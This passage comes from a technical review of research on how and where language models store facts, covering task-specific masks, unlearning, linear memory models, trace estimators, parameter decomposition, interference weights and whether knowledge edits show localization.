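$$\operatorname*{mean}_{f' \ne f^*} \big(p_-(f',t^*) - p(f',t^*)\big)^2 + \sum_{t' \ne t^*} \big(p_-(f^*,t') - p(f^*,t')\big)^2$$

Two matching terms penalize a mask that restores answers to these other questions. The sparsity term adds the shares of neurons and heads that the mask selects, which keeps the mask small.

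The researchers trained the masks for a fact one task at a time, and did not let any mask reuse components that an earlier one had selected. They used only facts that the model answered well on every task, and they tested each mask on wordings that were not used to train it.

The representative case is the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B. Setting a mask's components to zero lowered accuracy on the target fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Patching the components' activations into the prompt with the placeholder recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. Results were similar for four other relations and two other models. In Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on the target fell by 10% to 93%, while accuracy elsewhere changed by at most 2%. In that model, patching the fill-in-the-blank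 components for official languages also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions, which suggests that those two tasks share some components.

Masks also isolated tasks that require the model to produce an answer more cleanly than tasks that require recognition. The averages were 0.11 and 0.21 respectively, on a score where 0 means complete loss of the target and no side effects.

### Separate records or separate access

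Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode a fact separately for different tasks instead of drawing on a shared store. Alternatively, the tasks may have separate routes to one store, and the masks may identify those routes.

The earlier example of a neuron that acts as an address also applies to tasks. Suppose neuron $a$ is active only when an open question mentions the Eiffel Tower, neuron $b$ only when a multiple-choice question does, and both retrieve the same city from a matrix $M$. Then $a$ meets all three criteria for the open question, although only $M$ holds the city. The training objective would also steer the mask away from $M$, because removing the tower's entry there would harm both tasks and incur the specificity penalty. The search therefore excludes a shared store by design, even if the model has one.

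Elhelo and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if the tasks differed only in general circuitry for reading out answers, removing that circuitry would harm every fact in the task, and removing the store would harm the fact in every task. They observed neither. They add that a readout specific to both a fact and a task already encodes which fact it serves, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the distinction between storage and readout. But a readout can encode which fact is in question without encoding its answer, as neuron $a$ does.

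Another control removed the rule against reusing components. The masks for different tasks still shared little. Of the neurons in at least one of two masks, an average of 5% were in both, compared with 0.4% for random sets. The rule therefore cannot be the only thing that kept the masks apart. But the specificity penalty remained, which discouraged the masks from selecting anything that two tasks share, and even so the overlap was about twelve times the random level.

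One successful search also doesn't show what a different search would find. In small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same behavior perfectly, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists treating "a circuit" as "the circuit" among the common ways that claims go beyond their evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports such alternatives in real language models, though less often when the model is confident, as it was about the facts that Elhelo and colleagues used. A search for components that every task needs for one fact would complement their search.

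The wording of the prompts is a reason to suspect some sharing between the tasks. In the examples that Elhelo and colleagues print, an open question about France's capital and its multiple-choice version appear to be worded identically until the list of options begins. A left-to-right model computes its state at "France" from that token and the ones before it, so the state is the same in both tasks. If the middle layers retrieve the capital at that token, as Meng and colleagues hold, they do so in both tasks. A mask that affects only one task must then act on a later step, unless the model retrieves the capital twice at "France" and each task uses its own copy.

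A model also seems unlikely to learn a complete record of a fact for every task. Training changes the weights that are active on the training text, and few texts pose a multiple-choice question about any given minor landmark. If a model can answer such a question, it is probably using weights trained on ordinary sentences that state the fact. This argument is weaker for capitals and official languages, which do appear in quizzes.

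### Reasoning, unlearning and a test by editing

Elhelo and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% if the model answered directly and by 12% to 30% if it reasoned first. For each fact, the researchers then removed the components of the other task whose removal did the most harm. This lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers after reasoning. When one task's components are damaged, a model that reasons first thus seems to compensate by using those of other tasks. That would happen if each task had its own record, but also if writing "The Eiffel Tower is a landmark in Paris" let the model reach the same record by another route.

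Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, favor the second kind of explanation for recall failures in general. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four differently phrased questions about it, two of them reversed. By this standard GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Across models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Models also recognized answers to reversed questions that they could not produce. This evidence is all behavioral, so a defender of separate records can say that the model has a record for completing the passage but not for answering the question.

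Research on unlearning, which aims to remove chosen information from a trained model, shows the same dependence on format. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained Llama3-8B to refuse questions about famous people. The probability of the correct answer fell by 58% on direct questions but only 6% on multiple choice. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise found that forgetting was largely confined to the questions used in training. Ye and colleagues had more success with a rank-one edit that makes the model treat one person as another, such as Stephen King as Donald Trump. It lowered the probability by 71% on direct questions and 24% on multiple choice. Answers in both formats evidently depend on the model's representation of the person, but the model could use that representation to retrieve one record or several.

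*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for a shared store. Guo and colleagues edited the sport that models associated with particular athletes. Using one sentence format, they fine-tuned only the MLPs in the "lookup layers", where a probe's ability to read the sport from the model's internal state rises fastest. On multiple-choice questions, these models gave the new sport more often than models edited elsewhere, by a margin of more than 40%. The edits were also harder to undo. After Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, about 20% of the lost information about the other half came back, compared with up to 63% in models where they had used causal tracing to choose the location of the edit.

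If multiple-choice questions relied on a fully separate record, training on sentences should not have changed it. But the experiment covered only three sports, and the edits changed whole layers, which could contain several records that the fine-tuning altered together.

### What would decide between them

Editing the weights in one of Elhelo and colleagues' masks would not show whether the mask holds a record of the city or only an address for that record. If the open-question mask held only an address, an edit could still produce "Rome" by redirecting the question to the Colosseum's entry. The transplant test described earlier for entity cells avoids this problem. The experimenter would use the masks for open questions and for multiple choice to select which weights to copy from the Rome model into the Paris model. The test can separate a record from an address because the two models must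 have different records of the city but can use the same address.

| Weights copied from the Rome model | Prediction if each task has its own record | Prediction if the tasks share one record |
|---|---|---|
| Open-question mask | "Rome" on open questions only | "Paris" on both tasks |
| Multiple-choice mask | "Rome" on multiple choice only | "Paris" on both tasks |
| Everything outside the two masks | "Paris" on both tasks | "Rome" on both tasks |

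Real results would probably be less clear-cut. Some of the masks account for only a third of the model's accuracy on their target, so the experimenter should measure how far each transplant shifts the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", not just which is higher. A model might also have a shared record that most tasks use and an extra one for a format common in training. In that case, both the first and the last transplant would shift the logits on open questions partway toward "Rome".

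## The case for directions in weight space

A model could store each fact separately even if no layer, neuron or weight belonged to that fact alone. A weight matrix is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the matrix has entries. Each fact might correspond to a direction in that space. An editor would remove the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris by moving the matrix along that fact's direction. The move could change every weight a little and still leave the other facts intact.

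### Two facts in the same four weights

The simplest case is a linear memory, a matrix that stores pairs of keys and values as a sum of outer products:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}$$

Let the key for the Eiffel Tower be $k_E = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and the key for the Colosseum $k_C = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$. Let the value $v_P = (2, 1)$ stand for Paris and $v_R = (1, -2)$ for Rome. The matrix that stores both facts is

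$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both facts contribute to all four weights. Because the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, $Wk_E = v_P$ and $Wk_C = v_R$. A city's score is the dot product of the output with that city's value, so the correct city scores 5 and the other scores 0.

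Ablating the first neuron sets the first column of $W$ to zero. This lowers the score of the correct city from 5 to 2.5 for both landmarks and erases neither fact. Subtracting $v_P k_E^{\top}$ instead leaves only the second matrix in the sum. The tower's key then produces zero, while the Colosseum's key still produces $(1, -2)$, so this subtraction separates two facts that would look inseparable to an experimenter who ablated neurons.

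Training also gives a reason to expect this structure. At each token, plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix by an outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. The trained matrix is therefore its starting value plus a long sum of such products, and ROME's rank-one update adds one more. Real training matches this description only roughly, because a layer's inputs shift as earlier layers learn and common optimizers rescale each weight separately.

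The clean separation depends on perpendicular keys, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them. For keys of length 1 that overlap, the output is

$$W k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j$$

The sum on the right is cross-talk, the contribution of every other fact whose key resembles the one in use.

### How many facts fit

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, showed how an MLP can keep cross-talk low while storing far more facts than it has neurons. (A Hebbian memory is another name for the sum of outer products above.) They build the layer from a formula, without training:

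$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}$$

Here $A$ and $G$ are random matrices with $m$ rows, one per neuron, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Many current models use gated MLPs with a similar layout, in which $G$ is the gate matrix and its output passes through a non-linear function before the multiplication. The output matrix $B$ is a linear memory whose keys are the expanded vectors $\phi(k_i)$. On average, the overlap between two expanded keys is proportional to the square of the original overlap. Two keys of length 1 that overlap by 0.1 therefore interfere about as much as if they overlapped by 0.01.

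The same researchers' blog post, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), uses the example of a key for "France" and a value for "Paris". The layer stores that fact if its output for "France" has a larger dot product with "Paris" than with any other value. The difference between the two dot products is the margin. With $K(k, z) = \phi(k) \cdot \phi(z)$, the margin of fact $i$ over a wrong value $v_j$ is

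$$\gamma_{i,j} = \underbrace{(v_i - v_j) \cdot v_i \; K(k_i, k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - v_j) \cdot v_t \; K(k_t, k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

Garcia and colleagues proved that, for $F$ facts whose keys and values point in random directions, the smallest margin is at least $1 - C\sqrt{F \log F / (md)}$, where $C$ is a constant. All $F$ facts therefore have positive margins once $md$, and with it the number of parameters, exceeds a constant multiple of $F \log F$.

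Up to a constant, no design can need fewer parameters. With $F$ keys and $F$ possible values there are $F^F$ possible sets of facts, so it takes $F \log_2 F$ bits to specify one of them, and each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. (The construction itself assumes exact real numbers. At limited precision, the number of bits it needs grows by a further logarithmic factor.)

This result counts against the idea that each fact is stored in its own neuron. A neuron in this layer has about $3d$ parameters, so one neuron per fact would require about $3dF$ parameters, compared with a multiple of $F \log F$ when the facts share neurons. Ignoring constants, each shared neuron helps to store $d / \log F$ facts, which comes to hundreds when $d$ is in the thousands. Garcia and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that language models store facts at close to the best possible rate, in which case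 most facts cannot have their own neuron.

Garcia and colleagues also tested such layers inside a one-layer transformer. Attention delivers a slightly wrong key, so the transformer could use the stored facts only once the margin was well above zero. In another experiment, they trained a transformer on facts about books and their authors, around a fixed MLP that already held those facts, and then replaced that MLP with one that held a revised set. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing success, against 0.550 for the best existing editing method, and perplexity on other text rose by only 2%. The MLP clearly holds the facts in that model, but the researchers had put them there, and their analysis does not yet extend to pretrained models with many layers.

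One of their theorems states that any MLP, trained or not, equals a Hebbian memory of examples after a correction for how its neuron activations are correlated. This does not close the gap, because the theorem holds for any sufficiently varied list of inputs, each paired with whatever the MLP outputs for it. The weights alone do not determine which directions are the facts, since the same weights can be written as a sum over landmarks or as a sum over random vectors. The four-weight example has this ambiguity too, since $W$ is also the sum of two matrices that each contain one of its columns, which divides it by neuron instead of by fact.

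### Deriving a memory trace from four criteria

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) choose the directions from a layer's inputs. They take four criteria from neuroscience, where an engram is the physical trace of a memory, and turn them into conditions on a matrix.

Let $W_0$ be a weight matrix before learning and $W_1$ the same matrix afterwards, with $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$. The columns of $X^+$ are the layer's inputs on the target material, such as sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and the columns of $X^-$ are its inputs on everything else. The trace $W^+$ should meet these conditions as closely as possible:

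- *Sufficiency*: adding the trace to the untrained matrix produces the learned response, so $(W_0 + W^+)X^+ \approx W_1 X^+$.
- *Necessity*: subtracting it from the trained matrix restores the old response, so $(W_1 - W^+)X^+ \approx W_0 X^+$.
- *Specificity*: neither operation affects other inputs, so $W^+ X^- \approx 0$.
- *Reactivation*: the match has to hold for the layer's internal output, and not only for the network's final answer.

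Sufficiency and necessity both reduce to $W^+ X^+ \approx \Delta W X^+$. The total squared error is then

$$\mathcal L(W^+) = 2\,\lVert (W^+ - \Delta W) X^+ \rVert^2 + 2\,\lVert W^+ X^- \rVert^2$$

Write $\Sigma^+ = X^+ X^{+\top}$ and $\Sigma^- = X^- X^{-\top}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $W^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-) = \Delta W\, \Sigma^+$, and so

$$W^+ = \Delta W\, \Sigma^+ (\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$$

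where $\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which acts like an ordinary inverse but also works when some directions never occur in the inputs. Finally, Kwon and colleagues treat the network as blank before training and replace $\Delta W$ with the whole trained matrix:

$$W^+ = W\, \Sigma^+ (\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$$

When the tower is the target in the four-weight example, $\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-$ is the identity matrix and $W^+ = W k_E k_E^{\top} = v_P k_E^{\top}$. The estimator returns exactly the outer product that stores the tower's city.

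Sufficiency and necessity coincide here only because the derivation considers one linear matrix at a time. In a whole network, they can come apart.

### What happens when keys overlap

Now take three landmarks with the keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$, $k_2 = (0, 1)$ and $k_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, and let the first be the target. Then

$$\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^- = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^+ (\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

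Multiplying the second matrix by each key gives the trace's response as a multiple of $Wk_1$, the layer's normal output for the first landmark. The multiple is $0.75$ for the first landmark, $-0.25$ for the second and about $0.35$ for the third. Subtracting the trace leaves a quarter of the target's output and changes the output for the other two landmarks.

Kwon and colleagues include strict specificity, $W^+X^- = 0$, in their problem statement, but their formula does not enforce it when inputs overlap as they do here. They describe the result as a soft filter. Strict specificity would be useless here because $k_2$ and $k_3$ span the plane, so only the zero matrix sends both to zero.

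The problem gets worse as more keys share the same input dimensions. When the target is a single key, the recovered share is $k_i^{\top}(\sum_j k_j k_j^{\top})^{\dagger} k_i$, and the shares of all the keys add up to at most $d$, the number of input dimensions. In the example, the shares are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, for a total of 2. In a layer with 2,000 input dimensions and 200,000 equally important keys, the estimator would on average recover at most 1% of a single fact's output. An editor could multiply the trace by a hundred to compensate, but this would also multiply the leaks by a hundred.

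The estimator also separates inputs rather than facts. If the middle layers retrieve the model's stored facts about the tower at the token "Tower", then its city, height and builder share one key there, and the estimator cannot remove the city without also removing the height.

### Image classes and invented authors

The experiments target large sets of inputs, where these limits matter less. Kwon and colleagues removed one class of images at a time from trained image classifiers. They scored each edited model on how closely its accuracy matched that of a model retrained without the class, with 1 meaning identical accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the edited model scored 0.984, against 0.956 for the best competing method and 0.999 for retrained models compared with each other. The 0.984 score required tuning the subtraction to 0.6 of the computed trace. Subtracting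 the full trace, as the derivation prescribes, scored 0.930, slightly worse than further training on the other nine classes (0.952).

On the 100-class version, removing a class such as maple trees lowered accuracy on closely related classes, such as oak trees, by an average of 0.80 percentage points. Accuracy on unrelated classes hardly changed. The drop grew smoothly with the similarity between the classes, as expected from the overlap between their keys.

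For language models, they used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They started from a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on the whole set and tried to remove a tenth of it. Exact memorization is 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for a model that never trained on the removed questions. Their method lowered it to 0.028 in about two minutes of computation, while the best of eight methods that retrain the model reached 0.095. But their overall score was 0.82, against 0.95 for the strongest competitor, mainly because their privacy score was only 0.65. Statistical tests on the model's predictions could often distinguish it from a model that had never seen the text.

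Kwon and colleagues then asked which matrices hold the trace. Relative to $W$, $W^+$ was largest in the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens the model attends to, and the gate matrices, which help determine which MLP neurons become active. They repeated the removal on selected matrices.

| Matrices edited | Exact memorization | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.028 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.819 |
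| Query, key and gate | 0.076 | 0.928 | 0.661 | 0.819 |
| Query and key only | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.359 | 0.510 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.505 | 0.968 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

They conclude that the memory resides in the query, key and gate matrices. This conflicts with ROME and MEMIT, which write facts into MLP output matrices, and with the layers Garcia and colleagues built, in which $B$ holds the link from key to value.

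The table does not settle the conflict. Query, key and gate matrices control access, so editing them could stop the model from reaching an answer that other matrices still hold. The overall score in the last row also understates the edit's success, because it is a harmonic mean pulled down by a very low privacy score. In exact memorization, editing only the remaining matrices removed about half of the target material, slightly more than editing only the query and key matrices did.

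The size ratios are weak evidence too. The factor $\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$ depends only on a matrix's inputs. The query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive the same input, so any difference between their ratios must come from how strongly each matrix responds to the directions that are more prominent in the target text. Pretraining could have created that difference before the model was trained on the invented authors.

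### Is the trace what the model learned?

Kwon and colleagues could check one assumption directly because the model learned about the invented authors only in fine-tuning. Anything it stored about them must therefore be in the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. When the researchers used this difference in the formula instead of the whole matrix, exact memorization fell only to 0.617 and the overall score dropped from 0.82 to 0.45.

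Kwon and colleagues argue that an edit to one layer changes the inputs of the next, so errors build up unless the editor solves for the layers one after another. When the whole matrix is treated as the learned change, the target output is zero at every layer, and this problem disappears. They may well be right, but the successful version then suppresses each layer's response to the target text, including responses that predate the facts. They acknowledge that their method identifies a functional part of the trained network and does not reconstruct what learning changed. They have good evidence of control but much less evidence of storage.

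The four criteria are built into the formula, so finding that a trace meets them within one layer shows nothing new. The formula returns a trace for any division of the inputs, even an arbitrary one such as sentences with an odd or an even number of letters. The behavior of the whole network is a fairer test, since the derivation ignores non-linear functions and interactions between layers. The class removals pass that test. However, most of the experiments remove a trace, and those that add one mainly strengthen or combine attributes, such as glasses, that an image model had already learned. Giving an untrained network a fact by injecting a trace would be stronger evidence of sufficiency.

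The unit removed is also much larger than a single fact. A class of photographs or a tenth of a benchmark covers many inputs, so removing it successfully does not show that the same method could remove only the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

### Removing parts in any combination

The estimator needs someone to specify the target in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues instead let an algorithm search for the parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents,

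$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

in which $v_c$ is the direction a subcomponent reads and $u_c$ the direction it writes. The sum may have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent facts or features in superposition.

Since a matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, the training objective has to select a meaningful one. A second network assigns each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then scales the subcomponents by factors $m_c$ and runs the model with

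$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

An important subcomponent has to stay, but one with an importance of zero can be multiplied by any factor from zero (absent) to one (fully present). The output should remain almost the same for every permitted choice of factors. Testing every choice is impossible, so training tries random ones and also searches adversarially for the one that changes the output most. Other terms in the objective keep the number of important subcomponents small.

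Requiring every combination to work is much stricter than testing only the removal of all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look irrelevant in a simple ablation, although removing either one alone changes the prediction. The stricter rule also excludes a trivial solution in which every training text has its own made-up component that reproduces the right output. Such components would fit the data perfectly and reveal nothing about the model. The rule excludes them because they would interfere with each other when the adversary switched on several at once.

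Bushnaq and colleagues tested ablations on a prompt in which the model has to close an angle bracket. In the full model, removing a set of attention subcomponents in layer 1 lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In a reduced model, with the unimportant subcomponents scaled down to their importance values, the same removal left the probability near 1. When an adversary chose the strength of the unimportant subcomponents instead, the probability fell to 0.021. A researcher who ablated only the reduced model would have missed a part that the full model needs.

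The rule is less suited to finding redundant copies of a fact. If two subcomponents could each supply "Paris" and the second added nothing once the first was present, the method could mark only one as important without breaking the rule.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It produced 9,972 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at any token. The decomposition is only approximate. With only the subcomponents above 0.5 in importance kept, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% of its training compute. The decomposition also fails under a strong enough adversarial search. Its output diverged from the original's by 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and by 25.3 nats after 160. The researchers want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because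 an adversary can also exploit random noise in parts that the model is not using.

As a test, the researchers edited the model by hand. One subcomponent in layer 2 becomes important at the start of text emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that favors the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A small adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. When trained on only ten examples, the adapter did less damage than the hand edit to the surrounding text but more elsewhere. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

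None of these results locates an individual fact. The subcomponents they describe handle brackets, pronouns, emoticons and attention to the previous token, and they did not test any triple such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A model this small may store few facts of that kind. They also left out the embedding and unembedding matrices, so the search would miss anything stored there.

Work on larger models has not yet filled the gap. *Weights Read and Write Features* applies a related method to single matrices of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. It ties each weight component to a feature of the activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues train on the output of the whole model. A judge model was shown four texts that activated one component and one text that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right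 57% of the time for the new method on Qwen and 22% for adversarial decomposition, compared with 20% for guessing. With the new method, removing the components chosen for a target feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for adversarial decomposition.

The comparison comes from the new method's developers, who also dropped the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination because it gave mixed or worse results. So their components are easier to describe and edit, but have passed a weaker test of whether they are the parts the model uses. Their closest example to a stored fact is in GPT-2 small, where one component responds to NBC, ABC and Fox and passes its signal to another that is active in news-related text generally. This is knowledge about a category of organizations, not yet a fact about NBC.

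### Connections that training did not intend

Even with a perfect list of features, a researcher could not read a model's facts directly from its weights. Suppose the linear memory from the start of this section receives the key $(1, 0)$, for a landmark that never appeared in training. It outputs $(3, -1)/\sqrt2$, which gives both Paris and Rome a score of about 3.5. Someone inspecting the matrix would find a sizable connection from the new landmark to each city, but both connections would be by-products of the two stored facts.

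In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called such by-products interference weights and studied them in artificial networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, demonstrates them in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers calculated the virtual weights, meaning the direct effect of each token, position or feature on every other feature or output. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output favors "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse.

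To separate useful virtual weights from interference, the researchers measured how much each one changes the output probabilities and whether removing it raises or lowers the model's error. A weight's size did not predict either well. Some of the largest weights were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the pieces of Chinese characters, while others had no effect or increased the error. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But nearly half of a random sample of the virtual weights were helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a model with fewer than three million parameters. The researchers suspect that better features would reduce that number more than a better filter would.

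A large weight between the tower's representation and "Paris" is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the fact. The researcher also has to show that the connection affects predictions on real text and improves them. An editor also cannot always act on such a connection. A virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so deleting it does not correspond to any single change in the original parameters.

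Comparing the Paris and Rome models of the transplant test would avoid some of this interference. Many of the by-products of other facts would be the same in both models, so subtracting one set of weights from the other would cancel them. If facts are directions, the remaining weight difference in the layers that store the city should be close to a few outer products that map the tower's key to the difference between Paris and Rome. A weight difference spread over many unrelated directions would count against the view.

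## Does a successful edit show where a fact was stored?

Dai and colleagues changed facts by rewriting a few neurons, and Meng and colleagues did so by rewriting one matrix in the middle layers. Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found where the fact was stored. They reason that if changing only one part of the network makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, that part must have stored the tower's city.

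This needs a further premise, that the same edit would have failed elsewhere. The algebra gives a reason to doubt it. Take any MLP output matrix $W$, any non-zero key $k_*$ for the tower and any value $v_*$ that favors "Rome". The matrix

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\, k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} k_*}$$

turns $k_*$ into exactly $v_*$. This is ROME's update without its correction for overlapping keys, and it exists for every $W$, including one that never held anything about the tower. Whether the model then answers "Rome" depends on how later layers respond to the new output, not on what the layer stored before.

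### Editing the same fact at many layers

Hase and colleagues tested the premise on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts the model could complete. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, restoring five neighboring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and separately at eight other layers spanning the first to the last.

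If an edit works by replacing a stored answer, it should work best at the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect for that fact. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Meng and colleagues had shown that edits work best, on average, near the place where the average tracing effect peaks, but knowing the tracing effect for a particular fact adds almost nothing to a prediction of how well an edit will work at a given layer.

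Hase and colleagues got the same result with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE questions, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. A match between tracing and editing should be easiest to see for those facts.

The rewrite score is a weak test here because ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The paraphrase score is a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of its variance. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained share only slightly, to 30.3%.

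The high edit scores are more direct evidence that a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was stored, and this evidence holds even if causal tracing is a poor guide to storage. If a successful edit did show this, nearly every layer of GPT-J would have to store nearly every fact. If the model does keep that many copies, editing one layer changes its answer while leaving the copies in the other layers intact, so an edit can succeed without replacing every record of the old fact.

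Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For example, suppose layers 12 to 16 together add 6 to the logit of "Paris", and an edit makes layer 5 add 10 to the logit of "Rome". If the later layers' contribution doesn't change, "Rome" outscores "Paris" by 4, even though everything that favored "Paris" is still in place. Alternatively, as Hochman and colleagues suggest, the edit may change any step that recall depends on.

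Even the best layer to edit depends on the measure. Hase and colleagues had GPT-J write short descriptions of each subject before the edit, then measured how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to them. A large drop would mean that the edit had altered more than the one fact. Later layers generally did better on this measure, while earlier layers mostly did better on the others. A researcher who inferred where a fact was stored from the best layer to edit would therefore get different answers depending on the measure.

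### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

The results of tracing and editing may disagree only because tracing restores a true answer, while the standard edit inserts a false one. To check, Hase and colleagues varied the editing task and repeated the comparison with four methods: ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table shows the range across these methods of the variance explained by the choice of layer, and the most additional variance that tracing explains for any method.

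| Task | Aim of the edit, for the Eiffel Tower | Explained by layer (%) | Most that tracing adds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Rome" | 67.7 to 94.7 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise hides the tower's name | 6.7 to 75.1 | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Paris" less likely | 64.3 to 92.5 | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Paris" more likely | 38.3 to 90.5 | 1.1 |
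| Fact forcing | Answer "Paris" even when noise hides the tower's name | 34.5 to 69.7 | 3.2 |

The erasure row is the most telling. If tracing had found the weights that store "Paris", changing those weights should have been the best way to remove "Paris", but it was not.

Only fact forcing showed a notable relation with tracing, and only with fine-tuning, where tracing added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. Hase and colleagues attribute this relation to the noise, because neither the choice of target nor whether the edit raised or lowered a probability had mattered in the other tasks. Fact forcing and tracing both measure how well a layer can restore "Paris" in a run that noise has damaged, and the weights that best repair that computation need not be the ones that stored the fact. Hase and colleagues likewise conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, but not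 that tracing is wrong about where activations carry the fact.

### The best edit at a random site

An edit at a chosen site can look special because the experimenter found a good edit there and a poor one elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) showed how this can happen. They targeted truthfulness rather than a fact, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

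Wang and Veitch started from an existing method, inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a vector to each selected head's output while the model generates text. The vector is the difference between the head's average output on truthful answers and on false ones, scaled to the head's normal variation. Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The selected heads did far better on a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, and many random sets had no visible effect.

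That comparison meets the usual standard but is inconclusive, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. Where a probe does poorly, the vector is mostly noise, so the edit fails even if the head could control truthfulness. A fair comparison requires the best possible edit at every site.

To find it, Wang and Veitch turned the questions into pairs of one truthful and one false answer and trained the model to prefer the truthful one. They restricted the training to a rank-one change that writes only through the chosen heads. In one layer, let $o$ be the outputs of all heads joined together, $W_h$ the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$, and $S$ the chosen set. The change adds

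$$(a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. Training sets $a$, which determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input, and the vectors $b_h$, which determine what it writes.

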